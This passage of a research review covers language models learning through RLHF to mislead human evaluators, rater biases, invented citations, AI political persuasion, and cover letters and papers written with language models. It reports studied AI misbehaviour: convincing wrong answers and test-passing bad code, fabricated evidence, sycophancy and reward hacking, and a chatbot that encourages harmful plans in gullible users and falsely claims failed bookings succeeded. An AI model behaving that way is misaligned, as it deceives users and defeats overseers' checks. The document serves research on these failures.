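Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last row of the table gives the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues measured only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The students caught about 70 of every 100 wrong programs before the training and about 52 afterwards.

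Most evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, 76% of them with the general reward and 90% with programming. Students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading questions, a larger share of the evaluators who accepted wrong answers were completely sure of them after the training.

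### Consistent arguments and programs that pass

A reader can notice that an argument contradicts itself without knowing anything about its subject. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself in ways evaluators could notice. In one case, it explained why answer A was correct and then gave reasons for B, and the evaluator said it was unclear which answer the model supported. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for one answer, even when that answer was wrong.

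Consistency is usually a fair sign of reliability, because someone describing a passage can look back at it, while someone making things up has to remember what he has invented. That difference disappears if training rewards a model for being consistent even when it makes things up. Its readers would then lose a warning sign, inconsistency, that helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

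The trained model also gave more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Both versions invented evidence, but evaluators often found the earlier version's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with estimates of how many billions of dollars free access to research would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator cited these statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases the model quoted selectively. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly chose aliens. An evaluator complained that the earlier version's quotation did not support its answer, but accepted the lines the trained version picked.

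Training changed the model's wrong programs in a similar way. Before training, they usually failed the first test a student tried. Afterwards, some passed all three to five tests the student wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the earlier model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student tried.

Students also looked for lines likely to crash the program, such as an instruction to read past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer of them. The simple reward could produce this change without any information about what students look for, because a program that crashes fails the test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Students who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the model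 had learned to pass.

### What the training process had to work with

None of this required information about the evaluators. The general reward model learned from 38,716 pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 arguments and people's verdicts on them. In programming, the model practised on 2,165 problems, and its reward depended on the two simplest tests. The freelancers and students who later judged the results were never part of the training loop, so it could not have adapted the arguments to what a particular evaluator knew or suspected. (Whether a reward model is itself a model of people is a separate question.)

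In programming, the reward did reflect some knowledge of people, but that knowledge came from the researchers, who had watched how students work and designed the reward to match. They checked the match by measuring what correlated with a student's verdict on a program. Passing the two simplest tests correlated at 0.59, almost as high as another student's verdict (0.63) and higher than the program's correctness (0.49).

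The students wrote similar simple tests, though each was free to try inputs no classmate would think of, such as a very large number or an empty list. A program that passes one person's simple tests is therefore likely to pass another's, just as an egg that one reed warbler accepts is likely to be accepted by others.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answer, rewarding a reading answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged the new models' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The reading model was no longer rewarded for arguing well, and evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. The students judging programs became more confident and better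 calibrated. This suggests that the persuasive wrong answers came from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

A further experiment tested whether a developer could detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model's programs, the probe in this experiment did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign that a program was wrong, or its sign may have differed from the one the probe had learned to find.

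### A dispute over the training conditions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the experiment's code and argue that the training was unrealistic. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off after 482. The critics had GPT-4o, a larger language model, compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage.

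Under these conditions the model could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) in about 98% of its answers. It was therefore arguing for that answer whether or not it was correct.

They then fixed the set-up for the reading questions with the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. Its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, however, so it did not meet the critics' definition of reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without achieving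 what the signal is meant to measure).

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said shortened inputs are common outside the largest laboratories, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person in a hurry cannot check a long article either. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned the shortened inputs or the withheld passage, and that readers assumed the set-up was ordinary. A commenter on the same page agreed, pointing out that later papers cite the result as a natural example of training gone wrong.

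The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally want the model to see the document it is answering questions about. The paper's claim that misleading behaviour emerges from standard practice is therefore much weaker for the reading questions than it first appeared. However, the critique does less to weaken the claim that selection for approval can defeat people who played no part in the training. The evaluators in the human study had the passages, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their definition of reward hacking would not count a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance.

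The repaired experiment also gave the reward model a label showing whether each quotation matched the story word for word, so invented quotations no longer helped. The model could gain by answering correctly, and it learned to do so. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a model gains from persuasion when raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and gains more when it cannot find the right answers itself.

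The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward was a pair of tests that the original researchers chose to imitate students, and no human ratings went into it directly.

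Both tasks also gave the evaluators very little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which normally takes around 15 minutes to read, and the freelancers had three. Even before the training, they were wrong on more than 40% of the two-choice questions, where random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. People with an hour, or with more expertise, might have caught many more errors. The models are also small, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current systems.

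### Features that raters reward

A model can exploit raters only through features they respond to. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of language models' answers and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors lowered them much less, perhaps because they are harder to spot than a refusal.

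In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write as if they were either very knowledgeable about the topic or unfamiliar with it. They checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They thought the hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks may not have been perfectly neutral.

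Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its rated quality. It is hard to tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary, because the models also differed in other ways.

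Length has a similar effect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model had written each one. Length had the strongest link to ratings of any feature they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and cautious phrases almost nothing. People also judged longer answers more factual and informative, but the number of figures and names, which might be a better sign of factual content, made almost no difference.

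Longer answers may simply be better. Half of the answers in that study had 57 words or fewer, and an answer that short can easily leave out something useful. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality by having annotators compare better and worse answers, then rewriting the worse ones to reverse which answer was longer. It estimates that about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length, but notes that this need not be a bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a much weaker pattern in another dataset, where preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

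A weak pattern in raters' judgments can still affect training, just as slight agreement between judges was enough for selecting online profiles. If raters even slightly prefer longer answers, thousands of training updates can push the model toward them.

### Newer evidence about misleading answers

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction score. The training also increased four kinds of misleading language in answers to questions about products for sale: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, as Barbara does in the dishonest version of her conversation with Andy.

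A citation is another sign that readers tend to trust, but it helps them only if the source exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters at different stages of training. The raw versions, trained only to predict text, invented 4.8% of their citations. The rate was 56.7% in versions with further training, including training on human preferences. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in the further-trained versions but not, on average, in the raw ones.

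Naboulsi then trained a scoring model on surface features of the citations, such as how many there were, but not on whether they were real. It gave higher scores to the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers cited more. A hurried rater who counted references without looking them up would do the same. But Naboulsi had predicted that invented citations would increase most on the questions where the incentive to invent them should have been strongest, and they did not. Another possible explanation is that the models learned only to follow instructions, and so supplied references whenever someone asked for them. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not vary the reward during training.

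Some evidence comes from larger and more recent systems. Naboulsi recounts that Ren and colleagues (2026) found models reaching correct answers by invalid shortcuts at a rate of 2.2% on easy science problems and 37.4% on the hardest ones. These models were not deceiving a human reader, but they too relied more on shortcuts when doing the job properly was harder. Naboulsi also describes work by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a frontier-scale model in 80 environments chosen because a model could cheat in them, and flagged reasoning aimed at pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. A capable model may therefore represent the grader in some general way, even when its training provides no information about any individual grader.

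Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that exploiting flaws in reward models is a known issue in frontier systems and contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. A model can learn to agree with whatever a user has just said without first working out what she believes, because users often state their opinions in their questions. Sycophancy can therefore be as generic as confidence or length, even though users hold different opinions. It easily defeats a user's content check, since a claim she has already made will fit her beliefs.

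### What individual tastes add

Chen and colleagues' data allow a direct test of how much knowing the rater helps predict their ratings. Their basic statistical model, which used the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted which of two answers a person had rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding information about the person, such as her stated priorities, comments on earlier answers or earlier ratings, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the basic model with a better one that still ignored individual differences improved accuracy by 1.11 points.

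People did differ in stable ways. The average weight people gave to an answer's length was 0.23 on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. These people were hard to identify, because most participants had only about six conversations, and estimates from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with estimates from the other half. A system with years of someone's ratings might do much better.

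People's requests predicted their tastes better than their stated priorities did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight, but only 7% of participants ever clearly made such a request. Training on pooled ratings would push the model towards longer answers for everyone else, including people who disliked them but never said so.

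## Political persuasion with one message for everyone or a message for each person

Chen and colleagues could predict how someone would rate an answer almost as well without knowing who the rater was. Politics is a harder test of whether a system can influence people without modelling them individually, because most people already have views on subjects like immigration or taxes. These views differ, so a persuader who knew them should be able to choose better arguments. Researchers can measure this advantage by giving a language model personal details about some participants but not others, and comparing how far each group's opinions move.

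Such experiments measure persuasion, which is broader than deception. A reader may change her mind about sanctions because she has learned a relevant fact. The results still bear on deception, because readers apply the same checks to misleading arguments as to honest ones.

### Messages written for a particular reader

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran such an experiment with 8,587 American adults. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, occupation and political party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written, arguing for a position on one of four issues. For some readers, GPT-4 had one to nine true facts about them and instructions to use these in choosing its arguments, tone and style. For others, the facts were false.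 A third group read what the researchers called the "best message", which GPT-4 wrote with no personal data. A control group read no message.

The table gives the shift in support for the position, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Issue | True personal facts | False personal facts | No personal facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
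| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference may be due to chance. On China and NATO, the generic messages were clearly better. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no reliable difference, and no fact was more useful than the others.

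GPT-4 did use the facts about each reader. On NATO, messages based on true facts worked much better than messages based on false ones. Readers of accurately tailored messages were also slightly more likely to say their message would persuade someone somewhat like themselves.

A writer can have real information about a reader and still do worse than a generic message, as an invented example shows. Suppose argument A moves 80% of readers by 9 points and the other 20% by 4 points, while argument B moves the first group by 5 points and the second by 10. Sending A to everyone produces an average shift of

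0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0 points.

A writer who knew which group each reader belonged to could send everyone the better argument, for an average of

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2 points.

But suppose the writer has to guess the group from personal data, and guesses right 70% of the time in both groups. The average is then

0.8 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5) + 0.2 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4) ≈ 7.9 points,

which is slightly worse than sending A to everyone. Tailoring starts to pay only when the writer guesses right more than about 73% of the time.

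A writer who knew how unreliable his guesses were would ignore them and send the generic message, A, so personal data need never do harm. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, similarly argues that a personalised approach has all the options of a generic one and more, so the useful question is which kind of personalisation helps, and by how much. But GPT-4 had instructions to use the personal facts, whether or not they were a good guide.

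Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for their result. The best arguments may depend on the issue rather than the reader. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. It may also have assumed that everyone in a group holds the group's most common opinion, which could make its messages sound stereotyped. They cite earlier research finding that political messages tend to move people of different backgrounds in broadly similar ways. If so, most people respond to the same arguments, and a model of the individual would add little.

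Other studies of written messages disagree. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies of political ads matched to people's personalities and took a more favourable view of tailoring. The survey describes the gains from such ads as small but measurable, and they were gains in how persuasive people thought the ads were. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

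Personality may also predict what will persuade someone better than age or occupation does. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree with two critics that their own result does not show that personalisation is ineffective. They tested one model with one way of prompting it, and expect other experiments to find an advantage for personalisation.

### Personal details compared with other ways to persuade

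In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave language models better information about people than demographic facts. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Beforehand, participants rated their agreement with a position on the issue and explained their opinion in their own words.

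In some conversations, the model received the participant's rating and explanation. The researchers also trained some models on conversations that included this information and nine other details, such as the participant's party and trust in AI. In a third method, a reward model used the same information to choose between possible replies.

Across all methods, personal information added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. The experiments were large enough to detect this benefit, but other changes had much larger effects.

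| Change | Added shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computation in a model's initial training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |

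The reward model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, it chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates, much as the classifiers in the online profile experiments picked the profiles most likely to seem human. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. It added only 0.63 points on average for commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

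Some of the strategies the researchers tested depend on learning about the listener. Deep canvassing involves drawing out a person's views before arguing, and moral reframing ties the position to the audience's values. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, which produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence did best, with a shift of 10.6 points. The more checkable claims a model made under a given strategy, the more persuasive it was.

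### Many claims in place of the right one

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used that strategy to compare leading commercial models with human experts. They recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants and gave the models no personal data in advance. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

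The models also wrote more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did only as well as the debaters, who by then had received about eight hours of coaching with the AI that beat them. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

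A persuader who can make 37 claims may not need to know which of them will work. In the example of arguments A and B, a message that makes both arguments well will reach both groups without the writer having to guess who belongs to which. Suppose that each claim independently has a 10% chance of convincing a particular listener. The chance that at least one convinces her is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for *n* claims, which is 41% for 5 claims, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37.

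Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for why the number of claims matters. Each claim might instead add a little to the effect, or listeners might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make the number of claims a generic cue like length or confidence. The experiments do not distinguish between these three explanations, none of which requires a model of the listener.

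The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, implying a rise from about three to fewer than five. They still did as well as the limited models, which made about 12. Confident wording does not seem to explain the models' advantage, since the models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

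Paying attention to the individual didn't help the human persuaders much either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. These strategies were self-reported, though, and the persuaders may have paid attention to listeners without understanding them.

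### Debates in which GPT-4 knew its opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, estimated a much larger benefit from personal data. They had 900 Americans hold 600 short debates on topics such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

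The researchers compared each condition with debates between two people who had no personal data about each other. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent afterward were 81% higher. Without the facts they were 22% higher, a difference that chance could explain. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts, perhaps because they had little time to use them.

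Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew their article's claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. The claim resulted from a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The researchers now advise caution in crediting the result to personalisation.

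The interval is wide enough to include both no benefit and a benefit that more than doubles the odds. Each of the four main conditions had only 150 debates, far too few to detect a gain as small as the one in the British experiments. The result is therefore weak evidence that personal data helped, but it doesn't show that the data made no difference.

Personal data might also have been more useful in these debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so it had to choose a few claims rather than make dozens. They suspect that the personal facts influenced which issues GPT-4 raised, because its style was much the same with and without them. That choice would matter less if a model had room for every argument.

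Participants were also defending sides they had not chosen. Their arguments were a poor guide to their beliefs, so GPT-4 may have learned something from the six facts that it could not have learned from the debate. GPT-4's generic arguments were also weaker than those in the later experiments, which left more room for personalised arguments to do better. Without personal data, GPT-4 did about as well as an ordinary participant, whereas the generic arguments in the later experiments beat those of debating champions. These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause.

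### What people reveal by replying

As in the Turing tests, a model in a political conversation can read everything the other person has written. If a participant writes that she opposes sanctions because her brother exports machinery to China, the model has learned more about her opinion than it would have from her age and party. In a condition without personal data, the model therefore lacked information about the participant only at the start, and it could have formed a model of her as an individual after her first message.

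This may be why personal information added so little in the British experiments. Participants had explained their opinions before the conversation, and many of them probably repeated the same reasons during it. A model that had read the explanation in advance would have learned those reasons only a message or two earlier than a model that hadn't.

The experiments show that a conversational system needs little or no information collected beforehand to persuade people, but not that it can persuade them without a model of the individual. The studies of single messages are better evidence on that question, since a message written without personal data cannot adapt to its reader.

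In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a generic 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The single message therefore had about 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. The rest came from everything a conversation adds, including more time, more claims and replies suited to the person, so adapting to the individual probably accounted for only part of it.

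A stricter test would give some participants a fixed text with as many claims as a conversation, or show them replies that a model had written to somebody else. If these worked nearly as well as a real conversation, what people told the model would have added little to its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts ran a version of this test for single messages, using false facts about the reader. On two of the four issues, messages based on true facts worked no better than those based on false ones.

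### Learning which users to mislead

Some training rewards a model for using what people reveal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave positive ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. Their background descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent and rewarded responsible advice.

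Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else normal advice. The result held without any mention of gullibility in these users' descriptions.

A little arithmetic shows how the reward can favour this behaviour. Suppose encouragement turns a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up from a gameable user and does the reverse with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would please 2% of users and annoy 98%, so training would not favour it. But suppose the model encourages only users who show some sign of being gameable. If *h* is the share of gameable users who show the sign and *f* is the share of other users who show it, encouragement pays whenever

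0.02 × *h* > 0.98 × *f*.

If every gameable user shows the sign, the share of other users who also show it (*f*) has to be below about 2%. If the sign is more common than that among other users, the model's best policy would be to treat everyone well.

Training on ratings from paid annotators, as in Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF, would not usually teach a model to tailor its message to each person. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have on average. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, since the model could then learn something about them from their messages.

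In another setting of the same study, the chatbot learned to deceive users without sorting them. It tried to book a flight or a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give negative ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. It could tell everyone the same lie because no user could see that the tool had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

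The therapy chatbot's behaviour falls between a population-level model and an individual one. Training taught it a general rule about a type of user, and it applied the rule to anyone who seemed to fit. It didn't need a record of any particular person, but it did have to recognise something about the person it was talking to. A system trained without information about individuals may therefore still treat people differently.

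Targeting also made the problem harder to detect. The model scored about the same as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, probably because the test questions lacked the signs that triggered its harmful advice. The targeted deception appeared in only one conversation in fifty, whereas a developer could find a generic one by examining almost any conversation on the relevant subject.

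The study had no real users. In real conversations, signs of gullibility might be harder to read, and people's ratings may be less consistent than those of a language model playing a role. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting when users' weaknesses are visible, but it doesn't show how often they are visible.

### False claims and wary listeners

The models in the British experiments relied mostly on accurate claims to persuade people. A language model with web search rated 81% of their claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive methods tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

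When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The errors were apparently a by-product of making so many claims. Invented citations might similarly be a by-product of training a model to supply plenty of references.

Participants hardly noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Checking claims against existing beliefs would not help much here, because few people have beliefs that an invented statistic about NATO spending would contradict.

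None of these studies recruited especially suspicious people or paid participants to resist. Hackenburg and Margetts even told GPT-4 to try to pass as human and to hide the fact that it was tailoring its messages. The results therefore mostly concern people with ordinary opinions and ordinary caution, though a few bear on listeners with more reason to resist:

- Of the people in the 2026 experiments who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Disagreeing at the outset was not much protection.
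- The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge reduced its advantage but did not remove it.
- In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was no longer statistically significant on the topics that people felt most strongly about, although the estimate was still large.

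Knowing that the source is a machine may not help either. Participants in those debates recognised GPT-4 about three times out of four. People who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's view, but the study could not establish whether the belief caused the movement. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political ads matched to people's personalities kept an advantage over unmatched ads even when a pop-up warning appeared alongside them.

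People might be more careful about giving away money than about changing an answer on a survey. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised donations by 21 pence compared with a non-political chat, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The AI's influence therefore extended to small sums, but participants might guard larger ones more closely.

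When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This partly supports Mercier's view that political persuasion seldom has much effect. But it does not show that people detected any deception, since the effects of true and false claims may fade alike. Fading would also do little to protect people from a persuader who needed only a signature or a payment by the end of the conversation.

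## Cover letters and scientific prose after text generators

A cue that anyone can copy should stop persuading people once they notice how common the copies are. Language models let researchers see whether this happens, because they made one such cue, careful writing, almost effortless to produce. A relevant, well-written job application or a polished research paper used to take some time and skill. Anyone can now generate the text of either in seconds, and records from before and after the change show how readers responded.

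### What a tailored letter used to show

On Freelancer.com, employers advertise small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Employers there need a quick way to sort applicants. They get around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

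The researchers had a language model compare each letter with its job advertisement and answer nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the advertisement and understood how difficult the task was. The other four concerned general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. The final score ran from 0 to 18:

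score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points).

A letter got no tailoring points if it was almost identical to another the same worker had sent. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Galdin and Silbert also measured how long each worker took between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half. When a worker took longer than usual, the letter tended to score higher. Among workers who got the job, those who had taken longer were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers could not see how long a worker had taken, but they could roughly judge it from the letter.

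Employers were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored letters. Other things being equal, a letter scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. General qualities such as fluency had no measurable value to employers by themselves. Someone can paste one fluent letter into a hundred applications, but a tailored letter takes new effort each time. Tailoring therefore came closer than fluency to meeting Bacharach and Gambetta's condition for a trustworthy sign.

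A worker could write an excellent cover letter by tailoring it to the job advertisement, which every applicant could read, without knowing what the employer believed or suspected. So a cue can take a different form for each target and still be generic, as long as targets in general take it as a good sign.

### The same letters after ChatGPT

In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a one-click tool that writes a cover letter from the job advertisement and the worker's profile. Employers cannot see who used it. Galdin and Silbert compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release with jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

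| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

"Better" here means one standard deviation better. Reputation is a score the platform calculates mostly from a worker's past jobs and reviews. Letters written with the platform's tool averaged 11.88, more than twice the old average for all letters.

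Employers lost interest even though a reader could still tell a tailored letter from a generic one, since the scores varied more than before. A letter's score no longer predicted whether the worker would earn five stars. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this almost as well as before, so diligent workers were still applying, but employers could no longer identify them by their letters.

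Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found much the same in other jobs on the platform. They analysed more than 5 million letters from the eight months around the tool's launch, measuring tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with its advertisement. The link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. This measure uses no language model, so the results are unlikely to be an artefact of Galdin and Silbert's use of one language model to score text written by another.

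Good writing may also help applicants by making it easier for employers to see what they can do. Both papers mention work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which simpler writing software helped jobseekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Some writing help may therefore make an application clearer without disguising anything about the applicant.

### Complex prose in research papers

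Scientific prose can also act as a cue, because readers tend to think better of a paper written in clear but complex language. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether such writing still deserves this trust. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from three repositories covering the physical, biological and social sciences.

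To find papers that a language model had helped write, the researchers took abstracts from before 2023 and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They flagged later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewrites. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help but less likely if they did, although papers with those signs were more complex on average. This reversal appeared in all three repositories and remained after controlling for a paper's field and month. The same pattern held for promotional language, and it also appeared in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024.

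Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models made the papers worse. Authors with weaker results may have relied more on the models. Among flagged papers, complexity may also partly reflect how much of the text the model wrote. The detector was applied only to abstracts, and it probably missed authors who heavily edited the model's text.

The cause makes little difference to a reader who uses complex prose as a shortcut. Suppose half of all unassisted papers are complex, and 40% of these get published, compared with 30% of the plain ones. Suppose also that three quarters of assisted papers are complex, and 20% of these get published, again compared with 30% of the plain ones. These figures are invented, but the differences run in the same directions as in the study. The table shows what a reader would see if they couldn't tell which papers had help.

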